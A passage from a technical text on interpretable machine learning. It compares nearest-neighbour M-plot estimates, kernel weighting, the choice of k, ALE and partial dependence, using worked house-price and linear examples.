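At either end of the grid, all the neighbours that are not exact matches lie on one side of the grid value. The only house of 165 square metres has six rooms, but its neighbourhood averages five, so both estimates fall below its prediction of 385. The neighbourhood's average area is only 130 square metres, which lowers the observed-row estimate further. From one end of the grid to the other, the substituted-value estimate rises by 193 and the observed-row estimate by only 149.

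A fine grid also shows a staircase for observed rows and a sloping line with smaller jumps for substituted values. C, D and E remain the three nearest houses for every area between 60 and 75.5 square metres, so the observed-row curve is flat at 225 over that range. The substituted-value curve rises with the formula, from 220 to 235.5. Just above 75.5, F replaces C, and the observed-row curve jumps by 23 while the substituted-value curve jumps by less than 7.

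### What the choice between them changes

The observed-row estimate takes less computation because an analyst computes one prediction per row and reuses it for every grid value and every feature. With Charpentier's settings, the substituted-value estimate needs 49 predictions at each of 101 grid values, or 4,949 per feature. PD on the same grid needs 101,000.

Only the observed-row estimate completely avoids extrapolation. At 165 square metres, the substituted-value estimate includes the model's prediction for a house of that size with four rooms, because F has four. Such mismatches are small where the data are dense. In sparse regions, the neighbours are further away, and some of the invented combinations may resemble those that make PD unreliable.

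When $k$ equals the number of rows, the substituted-value estimate equals the PD estimate, and the observed-row estimate is a horizontal line at the average prediction. If the neighbourhood is too wide, a reader can therefore mistake a substituted-value curve for an M-plot when it is closer to a PD plot.

Neither version is always more accurate. Suppose $f$ is linear with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the mean of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is a straight line with slope $\delta$. Let $m$ be the average $x_1$ of the neighbours. The expected errors are then

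$$\text{substituted: } \beta_2\delta\,(m - x_1), \qquad \text{observed: } (\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta)(m - x_1) .$$

Substitution removes the part of the error that comes from $x_1$ itself. For the houses, both parts have the same sign, so removing one makes the error smaller. In Charpentier's example, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2\delta = -2 \cdot 0.7 = -1.4$, so the two parts partly cancel in the observed-row estimate, and substitution makes the error 3.5 times as large.

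This affects the ends of his curve. His grid runs from $-3.5$ to $3.5$, but few of 1,000 standard normal values lie beyond $\pm 2.5$. At $x_1 = 3.5$ the 49 nearest rows are essentially those with the 49 largest values of $x_1$, which average about 2.07. The true M-plot function there is $-0.4$, but in theory the substituted-value estimate is about 1.6 and the observed-row estimate about 0.2. Once the grid value is high enough that the neighbours stop changing, the substituted-value curve turns upwards with the slope of $f$, $+1$. Charpentier's finding that the neighbour curve matches the simple regression on $x_1$ therefore applies to the range where most of the data lie.

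The M-plot mixes effects because of the neighbours' values of the other features, so substituting the value does not remove the mixing. If the model does not use $x_1$, the estimates with and without substitution are identical.

### Fixed windows and kernel weights

Apley and Zhu's interval and Molnar's range of 28 to 32 square metres fix the width of the neighbourhood and let the number of rows vary. Nearest neighbours fix the number of rows and let the width vary. For 1,000 standard normal values, the normal distribution gives these approximate figures:

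| Grid value $x_1$ | Distance needed to reach 49 rows | Rows expected in a window that holds 49 at $x_1 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.5 |

Where data are sparse, the fixed window contains few rows or none, and the curve becomes erratic or breaks off. The nearest-neighbour average still uses 49 rows, but some of them are far from the grid value, so the curve looks equally steady throughout, even where it is very inaccurate. Plotting the distance to the $k$-th neighbour under the curve, or marking the observed values of $x_1$ along the axis, would show where the neighbours are far away.

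A kernel estimate also uses nearby rows but gives closer ones more weight:

$$\hat M_w(x_1) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(x_1)\, f(x_1, x_{i,2})}{\sum_i w_i(x_1)} .$$

The Epanechnikov kernel, a common choice, makes $w_i$ proportional to $1 - (d_i/\lambda)^2$ for rows at a distance $d_i$ below $\lambda$, and zero for all others. A row enters the neighbourhood with a weight of zero, and its weight grows as the grid value approaches it, so the jumps in the house example disappear. The width $\lambda$ can be constant, like a fixed window, or equal to the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. Liao shows that the second option combines smooth weights with a neighbourhood that widens where data are sparse.

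Weights alone do not solve the problem at the ends of the data, where most of the neighbours are still on one side. The textbook's remedy is to fit a weighted straight line to the neighbours at each grid value and use its height there as the estimate. For house H and its two neighbours, even an unweighted line fitted to the three observed predictions gives 386 at 165 square metres, close to the model's prediction of 385 for H, while their plain average is 330.

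In *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, Biecek and Burzykowski use the substituted value with Gaussian weights, which shrink with distance but never reach zero. For a categorical feature, the weight is 1 for rows in the same category and 0 for the rest, so no approximation is needed. The R package ingredients implements this, and its source file *Aggregates Ceteris Paribus Profiles* sets the kernel's default standard deviation to a quarter of the range of the plotted values. If every row has zero weight, the code returns zero rather than a gap.

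That default is very wide. In Charpentier's example, 1,000 standard normal values typically span about 6.5 units, so the kernel would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, compared with 1 for the feature itself. The weighted average of $x_1$ around a grid value $z$ is then only about $0.28z$, because the many rows near zero outweigh the few near $z$. The estimated curve would have a slope of about $+0.6$, whereas the true M-plot has a slope of $-0.4$ and PD has a slope of $+1$. Reducing the setting from 0.25 to 0.05 would change the estimated slope to about $-0.27$. An analyst who compares the package's "conditional" and "partial" curves at the default setting may therefore greatly underestimate the difference between the two averages.

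### Ties, and distances in several features

Ties are common when a feature takes few values. Suppose we condition on the number of rooms in the table of eight houses and want the average at four rooms with $k = 3$. Houses E and F have four rooms, while C, with three, and G, with five, tie for third nearest. The substituted-value estimate is 257 if we keep C and about 282 if we keep G. Keeping both gives 269, which does not depend on the order of the rows.

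Charpentier's code can fail to select any neighbours when a feature has many repeated values. It keeps only rows that rank below 50, and R's ranking function gives tied rows their average rank by default. If 200 rows match the grid value exactly, each has a rank of 100.5 and all other rows have larger ranks, so the code selects none. This problem does not arise with his data, which are continuous.

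For an M-plot of one feature, the search for neighbours uses only that feature. Tasks that condition on several features at once need a distance that combines them. Adding the squared differences makes the result depend on the units. D would be the nearest of the eight to a house of 70 square metres with four rooms, because its area differs by only 6 square metres, even though it has just two rooms.

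Standardised Euclidean distance divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation $s_j$ first:

$$d(x, x_i) = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - x_{i,j}}{s_j}\right)^2} .$$

In the table, the standard deviations are about 45.7 square metres and 1.7 rooms, so a difference of one room counts as much as 27 square metres. The nearest house is now E, with 80 square metres and four rooms.

Categorical features such as city district have no standard deviation. Gower distance handles them by giving each feature a score between 0 and 1 and averaging the scores. For a numeric feature, the score is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. A different district counts as much as the difference between the smallest and the largest house. If area and district are the only two conditioning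 features, every house in the district being conditioned on is at least as close as any house outside it.

Neither distance makes up for a shortage of nearby rows. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that the conditional distribution is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. If the features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an interval in one feature that holds 5 per cent of the rows has a width of 0.05. A ten-dimensional cube needs sides of 0.74 to hold the same share, so most of its rows differ greatly from the query in at least one feature.

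### A documented implementation: the xplainfi sampler

The R package xplainfi, which computes feature importance, can use nearest neighbours to replace a feature's values. Its conditional samplers draw each replacement from an estimate of the feature's distribution given the values of other features, rather than shuffling the column. The nearest-neighbour sampler does this by copying values from similar rows.

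According to *k-Nearest Neighbors Conditional Sampler*, the package's source file, the sampler finds the five training rows closest to the query on the conditioning features, picks one with equal probability, and copies its values of the features to be replaced. All the new values come from the same neighbour, so they form a combination that occurred in the training data. The conditioning features keep the query's values. If we condition on an area of 70 square metres with $k = 3$, the sampler would take the number of rooms from C, D or E, and the model would predict 230, 210 or 250, each with probability one third. Over many draws, the average prediction approaches the substituted-value estimate of 230.

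The sampler uses standardised Euclidean distance if all the conditioning features are numeric, and Gower distance otherwise. The xplainfi tutorial *Feature Samplers* demonstrates Gower distance with penguin data, replacing a bird's bill length with that of a bird similar in island and body mass. The documentation describes an option for choosing the distance, but the constructor has no such argument. If several rows tie as the fifth-nearest neighbour, the sampler keeps them all. With no conditioning features, it draws from the whole data set, which is marginal sampling.

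mlr-org, the project that publishes the package, relates the method to hot-deck imputation, in which a statistician fills a gap in one survey response with the answer of a similar respondent. Its reference page lists the advantages as speed, no model to fit, no assumed distribution, and support for mixed feature types. For its own conditional importance measure, however, xplainfi uses a sampler based on adversarial random forests by default. The tutorial calls that sampler the most flexible and recommends nearest neighbours for simple, fast sampling.

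The documentation lists four limitations: the results are sensitive to $k$, the sampler needs the full data set whenever it draws, a small $k$ can produce duplicates, and the method may not extrapolate well to new regions. Duplicates arise because there are only a few neighbours to draw from. Without ties, for example, five neighbours provide at most five different replacements, however many draws one takes. Newer versions can return several draws per row, which makes an average less random but does not add neighbours.

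The documentation does not mention two further consequences of the source code. First, the code does not exclude the query row from its own neighbours. If that row is in the stored data and there are no ties, one draw in five returns its original value and leaves the prediction unchanged, which lowers the measured importance. Second, setting $k = 1$ fails in the version documented in February 2026. When R's `sample` function is given a single row number, such as 37, it draws from the integers from 1 to 37, so the sampler may copy a row far from the query.

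For a query far outside the data, the sampler still returns one of the five nearest rows, however distant, and gives no warning.

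## The number of neighbours: bias against variance

Choosing the number of neighbours, $k$, for an M-plot means trading variance against bias. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one data set to another, and it is high when $k$ is small. Bias is the gap between the estimate's average over many data sets and the true M-plot function, and it usually grows with $k$. The model $f$ stays fixed, so "true" means true of the model.

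### Variance falls with k

In the substituted-value estimate, each neighbour contributes one prediction $f(x_1, x_{i,2})$. These predictions differ only because the neighbours have different values of the other features. If the neighbours are close to $x_1$, those values are roughly $k$ independent draws from the conditional distribution, and an average of $k$ independent draws has one $k$-th of the variance of a single draw:

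$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat M_{\text{sub}}(x_1)\big) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x_1, X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1\big)}{k} .$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, so halving it takes four times as many neighbours. Measurement error in the outcomes does not add to the variance, because the estimate uses only predictions. In the house example, the variance exists because houses of the same size have different numbers of rooms. If the model used only living area, all the neighbours would give the same prediction, and the substituted-value estimate would be exact with a single neighbour.

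The formula does not include the number of rows $n$, so with five neighbours the standard error is the same for a million rows as for a thousand. The documentation of xplainfi's *k-Nearest Neighbors Conditional Sampler* claims convergence to the true conditional distribution only if $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ shrinks to zero, but the sampler's default of five does not change with the size of the data set. This fixed default matters less for feature importance than for M-plots. The package averages importance over many query rows, so the errors of individual draws partly cancel, whereas each point of an M-plot relies on its own neighbours.

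The George Mason University lecture notes *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* mention that some people call $n/k$ the effective number of parameters, because dividing the data into separate groups of $k$ rows would give $n/k$ averages to estimate. For 1,000 rows, that is 200 parameters with $k = 5$ and two with $k = 500$.

### Bias grows with the width of the neighbourhood

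A window that extends a distance $h$ on either side of $x_1$ contains about $2h \cdot n\,p(x_1)$ rows, where $p$ is the density of $X_1$. Setting this equal to $k$ gives the half-width of the neighbourhood:

$$h \approx \frac{k}{2n\,p(x_1)} .$$

To see what this width does to the estimate, hold $x_1$ fixed inside $f$ and let $q(z) = E[f(x_1, X_2) \mid X_1 = z]$. This is the average prediction we would get by taking the other features from cases at $z$ and the first feature from the grid value. The target is $q(x_1) = M(x_1)$, but the neighbours supply an average of $q(z)$ over the window. Near $x_1$,

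$$q(z) \approx q(x_1) + q'(x_1)(z - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2} q''(x_1)(z - x_1)^2 .$$

If $q$ is curved, the last term does not average out, because $(z - x_1)^2$ has a mean of $h^2/3$ over the window. The middle term would average out if the neighbours were spread evenly. Where the density slopes, however, more of them lie on the denser side, and the mean of $z - x_1$ is about $h^2 p'(x_1)/(3p(x_1))$. Adding the two contributions and inserting the half-width gives

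$$\text{bias} \approx \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 \frac{p\,q'' + 2q'p'}{24\,p^3} ,$$

with every function evaluated at $x_1$. Biau and Devroye (2015), in *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method*, prove this result for nearest-neighbour regression, along with the $1/k$ rule for the variance. They assume that the regression function and the density are smooth near the point and that the density there is positive.

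For the observed-row estimate, the same formula holds with $M$ in place of $q$.

Substitution has an advantage with a random forest, whose predictions jump wherever a tree splits on $x_1$. The M-plot function can jump there too. Averaging predictions for observed rows from both sides of a jump spreads it over the width of the neighbourhood. Substitution evaluates every neighbour at $x_1$ itself, so the jump stays sharp and only changes in the distribution of the other features cause bias.

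### The best k for a smooth curve

Write $V$ for the conditional variance of the predictions and $B$ for the factor that multiplies $(k/n)^2$ in the bias. The expected squared error at $x_1$ is the variance plus the squared bias:

$$\frac{V}{k} + B^2\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^4 .$$

The first term falls as $k$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k^* = \left(\frac{V}{4B^2}\right)^{1/5} n^{4/5} .$$

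Biau and Devroye derive the same power of $n$ for one feature. With ten times as many rows, the number of neighbours should be about 6.3 times as large. The neighbourhood still narrows by more than a third, and the typical error falls by 60 per cent, whereas the error of an ordinary average would fall by 68 per cent.

At $k^*$ the squared bias is a quarter of the variance, so the bias is half the standard error. A $k$ that makes the squared bias equal to the variance is therefore somewhat too large. At $k^*$, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate would contain the true value about 92 per cent of the time instead of 95, because the bias shifts the interval's centre away from the true value.

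The recommended $k$ grows more slowly under weaker assumptions. If the regression function need only have a bounded slope, and the aim is a small average error over the data, Biau and Devroye's bound for one feature leads to a $k$ that grows as the square root of $n$.

The bias does not have to rise steadily with $k$ either. *Minimum discrepancy principle strategy for choosing k in k-NN regression* (2020) points out that the variance term always falls as $k$ grows, but the bias term can behave in any way between $k = 1$ and $k = n$. For a wavy curve, averaging over a whole wave could give less bias than averaging over half of it.

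### The linear example with 1,000 rows

In the linear example, $f = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.7, the conditional variance of $X_2$ is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, so the predictions have a conditional variance of $4 \cdot 0.51 = 2.04$. The standard error with $k$ neighbours is $\sqrt{2.04/k}$ at every $x_1$. The bias of the substituted-value estimate is $-1.4(m - x_1)$, where $m$ is the expected mean of the neighbours' $x_1$ values. We can calculate $m$ from the normal distribution.

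At $x_1 = 2$ the density is 0.054. With $k = 50$, the approximate half-width is $50/(2 \cdot 1000 \cdot 0.054) = 0.46$, and the bias formula gives $0.20$, the same as the standard error. The exact calculation gives a half-width of about 0.43 and a neighbour mean of about 1.88, so the estimate averages 0.36 when the true value is 0.2, and the bias is closer to 0.16.

The approximation fails at $x_1 = 3$. It gives a half-width of 5.6 and a bias of about 45 because it assumes that the density near 3 continues in both directions. The 50 nearest rows are actually the 50 with the largest $x_1$, and their mean $x_1$ is about 2.06. The estimate therefore averages $1 + 3 - 1.4 \cdot 2.06 \approx 1.1$, while the true value is $-0.2$.

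| $k$ | Standard error | Bias at $x_1 = 1$ | Bias at $x_1 = 2$ | Bias at $x_1 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 3.1 |

The standard errors are calculated for a fixed set of neighbours. They leave out the variation that comes from where the neighbours happen to lie, which is smaller and matters mainly at the ends of the range.

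No single $k$ is best for the whole curve. Of these three values, 50 is best at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$, and 5 is best at $x_1 = 3$. The formula for $k^*$ gives about 170 neighbours at $x_1 = 1$ and 38 at $x_1 = 2$. At $x_1 = 0$ the bias is zero for every $k$, because the neighbours lie symmetrically around that point, so the largest possible $k$ is best there.

The standard error does not reflect the bias. At $x_1 = 3$ with $k = 50$, an interval of two standard errors around the average estimate runs from 0.7 to 1.5, well above the true value of $-0.2$. A larger $k$ would narrow the interval and move it further from the true value.

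### What happens as k approaches n

As $k$ approaches $n$, the two estimates move gradually towards the limits already described, the PD estimate for substituted values and a flat line for observed rows. In the linear example, we can follow the change through the average slope of each curve between $x_1 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$, where the true M-plot function has a slope of $-0.4$:

| $k$ out of 1,000 | Substituted value | Observed rows |
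|---|---|---|
| 5 | $-0.40$ | $-0.40$ |
| 50 | $-0.39$ | $-0.40$ |
| 500 | $+0.02$ | $-0.28$ |
| 900 | $+0.73$ | $-0.08$ |
| 1,000 | $+1.00$ | $0.00$ |

With half the rows as neighbours, the substituted-value curve is almost flat in the middle. A reader might conclude that $x_1$ has no effect, although the M-plot slopes downwards and PD slopes upwards. Beyond $x_1 = 2$, the curve rises with a slope close to $+1$, like PD. The slope of the observed-row curve has the right sign but is too shallow.

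Plotting both estimates at the same $k$ is a quick check for a neighbourhood that is too wide. The estimates differ only because $f$ changes between the neighbours' own $x_1$ values and the grid value, so a visible gap means that this change is not negligible. The check can miss a problem if $f$ depends only weakly on $x_1$, since the two curves then nearly coincide at any $k$.

### The ends of the curve

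In the interior, neighbours on one side largely offset those on the other, which is why the bias is proportional to the square of $k/n$. At the end of a feature's range, all the neighbours lie on one side, so nothing offsets them. Suppose that the density stops abruptly at the smallest possible value, as it does for a uniform feature. The neighbourhood there must extend a distance $k/(np)$ in the only available direction, and the neighbours' mean lies half that distance away. The bias is then about

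$$q' \cdot \frac{k}{2np} ,$$

which is proportional to $k/n$ itself. The squared bias grows as $(k/n)^2$ instead of $(k/n)^4$, and the best $k$ at that point grows only as $n^{2/3}$. Biau and Devroye's result does not cover such a point, because it requires a smooth, positive density on both sides.

A normally distributed feature has no abrupt end, but its density in the tails is so low that the effect is similar or worse. Between $x_1 = 2$ and $x_1 = 3$, the true M-plot function falls by 0.4, while the expected substituted-value estimate with $k = 50$ rises by about 0.75. This is the same upturn as at the end of Charpentier's curve.

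Stute (1984), in *Asymptotic Normality of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*, found that smoothed nearest-neighbour estimates are more efficient than kernel estimates where few observations are expected near the point. This is a reason to prefer them in sparse regions, but it does not make the estimate at $x_1 = 3$ accurate. The simplest protection is to end the plot where the neighbours become one-sided, for instance at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the feature. Using a smaller $k$ near the ends or fitting a local straight line also reduces the bias, but makes the curve noisier there.

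### Choosing k by cross-validation

The formula for $k^*$ contains slopes, curvatures and densities that the analyst does not know. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which tests each candidate $k$ on rows left out of the average. Cross-validation suits the M-plot because $M(x_1)$ is the regression of the model's predictions on $x_1$, so the target is $f(X_1, X_2)$, which we can compute for every row without outcome data.

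Leave-one-out cross-validation works as follows. For each row $i$, remove it, estimate the M-plot at $x_{i,1}$ from its $k$ nearest remaining rows, and compare the estimate with the model's prediction for row $i$. The score for $k$ is

$$\mathrm{CV}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(x_{i,1}, x_{i,2}) - \hat M_k^{(-i)}(x_{i,1})\Big)^2 ,$$

where the superscript marks the omission of row $i$. On average, this score equals the conditional variance of the predictions plus the squared error of the curve. The first part is the same for every $k$, so the $k$ with the lowest score should be close to the one with the most accurate curve. Leaving the row out is essential. If each row could be its own neighbour, $k = 1$ would predict every row perfectly and would always win.

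Azadkia (2019) proves in *Optimal choice of k for k-nearest neighbor regression* that this procedure selects a nearly optimal $k$ under fairly general conditions, even when the smoothness of the regression function is unknown. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every point. In an M-plot, the noise is the spread of predictions among cases with the same $x_1$. This spread is constant in the linear example, but an interaction can make it vary with $x_1$.

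The cross-validation should use the same version of the estimate as the plot, although substitution takes up to $k$ new predictions per row. In the linear example, the expected error averaged over 1,000 normally distributed rows is smallest at about 175 neighbours for the observed-row estimate and about 60 for the substituted-value estimate, whose squared bias is twelve times as large at any given $k$. An analyst who tuned $k$ on observed rows and then plotted substituted values with 175 neighbours would get a curve that averages about 0.96 at $x_1 = 2$, where the true value is 0.2.

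The score is also rather flat. For observed rows, its expected value falls only from 2.08 at $k = 50$ to 2.06 at $k = 175$, because nearly all of it is the unavoidable spread of 2.04. Chance can therefore move the minimum a long way in a single data set, so it is sensible to draw the curve at several values of $k$ as well. *MCIR* (2026), a method for explaining models with dependent features, runs a similar sensitivity check on its estimates of mutual information, which measures how strongly variables depend on one another. It uses 5, 10 and 20 neighbours, which would be low for an M-plot of 1,000 rows.

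Cross-validation cannot guarantee accuracy at the ends of the curve, because it averages over rows and few rows lie there. Of 1,000 standard normal values, about three are more than 3 from zero. With 60 neighbours, the best number on average, the substituted-value curve has a typical error of about 0.25 over the data but a bias of about 1.4 at $x_1 = 3$. Beyond the largest observed value there are no rows to leave out, so the score does not measure the curve's accuracy there.

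To check for the problem, one can average the signed differences between the predictions and the curve over the outermost rows. In this example, about 23 rows have $x_1$ above 2. With $k = 60$, their predictions should lie about 0.55 below the curve on average, with a standard error of about 0.3. A difference of this size suggests a problem, but the estimate is too imprecise to use for correcting the curve.

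### Errors that come from the model

Everything so far has treated the fitted model as given and asked how accurately a finite data set reveals its M-plot. If the aim is to learn about the true regression function, errors in the model also count. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate the two kinds of error for PD and for accumulated local effects (ALE), the method that Apley and Zhu proposed, which adds up small changes in $f$ within narrow intervals of a feature. They split the error of an estimated curve, relative to the same curve for the true function, into four components:

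- Model bias is the systematic error of the fitted models, averaged over many training sets.
- Estimation bias is the systematic gap between a model's own curve and the estimate of it from finite data.
- Model variance is the variation that comes from training on different samples.
- Estimation variance is the variation that comes from averaging over different rows with the model held fixed.

PD has no estimation bias if the rows used for averaging were not used in training. Its estimation variance is the variance of $f(x_1, X_2)$ over the marginal distribution, divided by $n$. For ALE with $K$ intervals, the estimation variance depends on the number of rows in each interval and is roughly proportional to $K/n$. ALE also has an estimation bias, caused by the width of its intervals and by any empty intervals.

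Heiß and colleagues tested this with three simulated data settings: two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9 and an interaction between them, a standard benchmark with independent features, and a physics formula for wave interference. They drew data sets of 1,250 and 10,000 rows and fitted two kinds of model, XGBoost (boosted trees) and a generalised additive model (a sum of smooth curves) with terms for pairs of features. They tuned each model once for accuracy and once to overfit, and repeated every combination 30 times.

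They also compared averaging over the training rows, over a validation set of a fifth of the rows, and over the held-out rows in five-fold cross-validation. For cross-validation, they fitted five models, each on four fifths of the data, computed each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves.

Any extra bias from using the training data was negligible, even for overfitted models. The size of the averaging sample mattered more. The small validation set gave noisier curves, especially for ALE, while the training data and cross-validation usually gave the lowest errors. Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models, because averaging five models reduces model variance.

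The ALE curves had higher variance when each local average used few rows. The validation set had 250 of the 1,250 rows, so the 100 grid points left only two or three rows per interval. For an interacting feature in the benchmark with independent features, the variance of the tuned XGBoost model's ALE curve was 0.094 on the validation set and 0.034 on the training data. For PD the corresponding figures were 0.028 and 0.022, and most of that was model variance.

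In a separate experiment, Heiß and colleagues applied both methods to the true function instead of a model, with sample sizes from 10 to a million. For a feature with an interaction, PD's error fell roughly as $1/n$, while ALE's error was closer to $K/n$ in small samples and approached $1/n$ in larger ones. For a feature without interactions, PD's error was negligible at every sample size once the curves were centred, and ALE's error dropped sharply when $n$ reached $K$.

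Some errors remained large even with more rows. In the correlated setting, the tuned XGBoost model's PD curve for the first feature had a mean squared error of 0.30 on validation data with 1,250 rows in total, and variance accounted for only 0.012 of that. With 10,000 rows the error was still 0.18. The tuned additive model, which could represent the true function, had an error of 0.009 with 1,250 rows. Extrapolation probably explains the difference, since XGBoost's ALE error in the same setting fell from 0.047 to 0.005 as the data grew.

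Heiß and colleagues do not study M-plots, but their four-way split would carry over because the algebra requires only a fixed target and finite variances. The two model components would also carry over, but the model's errors would be weighted by the conditional distribution instead of the marginal one.

The estimation components differ more. An M-plot has estimation bias even on fresh data, because its neighbourhoods have width. Its estimation variance is proportional to $1/k$, where $k$ corresponds to the number of rows per interval in ALE. Unlike in centred PD and ALE, this variance need not disappear when a feature has no interactions. The linear example has no interactions, so the estimation variance of centred PD and of ALE would be zero, but the M-plot with 50 neighbours still has a standard error of 0.20. This is because the neighbours' values of $x_2$ enter the M-plot directly, whereas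 ALE uses only differences in $f$, in which an additive $x_2$ term cancels.

The advice to average over the training data is plausible for M-plots too, but it is untested. By the $n^{4/5}$ rule, using 250 rows instead of 1,250 would increase the typical error at the best $k$ by a factor of about 1.9. The simulations don't cover the ends of the curves, because Heiß and colleagues dropped the first and last grid points to avoid boundary effects.

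## Plots that condition without mixing effects

More data make an M-plot more accurate but do not separate the effects it mixes. Apley and Zhu's accumulated local effects (ALE) method separates them by averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. A second method splits the data into groups in which the features depend less on one another and draws a PD curve for each. Both methods evaluate the model at points closer to the data than an ordinary PD plot does.

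### How ALE works

The local effect of $x_1$ is the rate at which $f$ changes when $x_1$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. ALE averages this rate over the cases that have a given value of $x_1$, and then adds up the averages from the smallest value onwards:

$$\mathrm{ALE}(x_1) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x_1} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(z, X_2)\,\Big|\,X_1 = z\right] dz \;-\; c .$$

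The constant $c$ gives the curve an average of zero over the data, so the curve shows changes in the prediction and not its level. Trees and forests have no useful derivatives, so the estimate uses differences over short intervals:

1. Divide the range of $x_1$ into $K$ intervals that hold equal numbers of rows. Call the boundaries $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$.
2. For each row in an interval, predict once with $x_1$ set to the upper boundary and once with $x_1$ set to the lower boundary, leaving the row's other values alone. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
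3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the curve's mean over all rows.

Before the last step, the estimate at a value in interval $m$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,2}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,2})\big] ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$.

The eight houses from the nearest-neighbour example are priced at $100 + x_1 + 20x_2$. Splitting them by floor area into four intervals of two houses each gives boundaries at 32, 40, 64, 100 and 165 square metres. House C, with three rooms, lies between 40 and 64. The model prices it at 224 if it has 64 square metres and at 200 if it has 40, a difference of 24. It prices House D, which has two rooms and is in the same interval, at 204 and 180, also a difference of 24. The average differences in the four intervals are 8, 24,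 36 and 65. The curve adds these up, so it rises by 133 from the smallest house to the largest, the same amount the formula adds for 133 more square metres. The two nearest-neighbour estimates of the M-plot rose by 193 and 149 over the same range.

ALE needs two predictions per row, however many intervals there are, while PD needs one per row for every grid value. On a data set of 17,393 rows with $K = 100$, Apley and Zhu computed each ALE curve in under a second on a laptop and each PD curve in about five seconds. For plots of two features at once, ALE took under a second and PD took about eight minutes.

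Choosing the number of intervals involves a trade-off similar to choosing $k$ for neighbours. Many narrow intervals make the curve shaky, and a few wide ones hide detail. Heiß and colleagues found that ALE is particularly sensitive to sample size, and this trade-off is one reason. Wide intervals also bring back some extrapolation. In the last interval of the house example, the model predicts the price of a five-room house as if it had 165 square metres, although the real house has 125.

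### Why the differences come before the average

In an additive model, $f = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, both predictions for a row contain the same $g_2(x_{i,2})$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $g_1(z_k) - g_1(z_{k-1})$, and the sum of these differences over $k$ is $g_1$ up to a constant, however strongly the features correlate. Apley and Zhu compare this to a paired experiment, in which each subject serves as its own control. The subtraction must come before the averaging. If we first averaged the predictions at 40 and at 64 square metres, the two averages would use different houses, and their difference would include the effect of the larger houses' extra rooms.

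The slope of the M-plot shows what ALE leaves out. As $x_1$ increases, the M-plot changes for two reasons: $f$ responds to $x_1$, and the typical values of the other features shift. For smooth functions and densities,

$$M'(x_1) = E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,\Big|\,X_1 = x_1\right] + \int f(x_1, x_2)\,\frac{\partial p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{\partial x_1}\,dx_2 .$$

ALE accumulates only the first term. In the linear example, $f = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.7, the first term is $+1$ and the second is $-1.4$. They add up to the M-plot's slope of $-0.4$, while ALE and PD both have a slope of $+1$.

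If the model does not use $x_1$, every difference is zero and the ALE curve is flat. More generally, as Heiß (2026) explains in *SAILS*, a local effect depends only on the feature's main effect and the interactions that involve it. A strong effect of another feature cannot enter the curve merely through correlation.

### Evidence from simulations and bike rentals

In the neural-network simulation described earlier, where PD often failed, Apley and Zhu found that the ALE curves were close to the true ones on all 50 data sets. This success required the model to learn the right slopes near the data, which a good test score does not guarantee. A model that had learned $x_1 + x_1^2$ instead of the true $x_1 + x_2^2$ would predict almost as well on such data, but its ALE curve for $x_2$ would be flat, which is correct for the model but not for the outcome.

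The problem was milder in Grömping's forest with the almost flat PD curve. The forest's ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the data but declined slightly at both ends.

Apley and Zhu fitted a neural network with ten hidden nodes to hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The eleven features included the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which also takes humidity and wind into account. The network's cross-validated $R^2$ was about 0.90. The ALE curve for feeling temperature rose until about 26 °C and then fell, while the PD curve kept rising, even above 40 °C.

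They prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense: few people enjoy cycling in extreme heat. This is a reasonable argument but weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knows the true curve here. Common sense is also not quite the right standard for either plot, since both plots hold the actual temperature fixed while they change the feeling temperature, and our intuition about hot days concerns the two temperatures rising together. A model could divide the effect of heat between two such similar features in many ways without predicting much worse.

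### A product of two correlated features

ALE and PD agree for every additive function, but interactions can separate them. Take the earlier product, $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal, jointly normal, and have correlation $r$. The three curves for $x_1$ are:

| Curve | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PD | $x_1 \cdot E[X_2]$ | $0$ |
| M-plot | $x_1 \cdot E[X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1] = x_1 \cdot r x_1$ | $r x_1^2$ |
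| Centred ALE | accumulate $E[X_2 \mid X_1 = z] = rz$, then centre | $r(x_1^2 - 1)/2$ |

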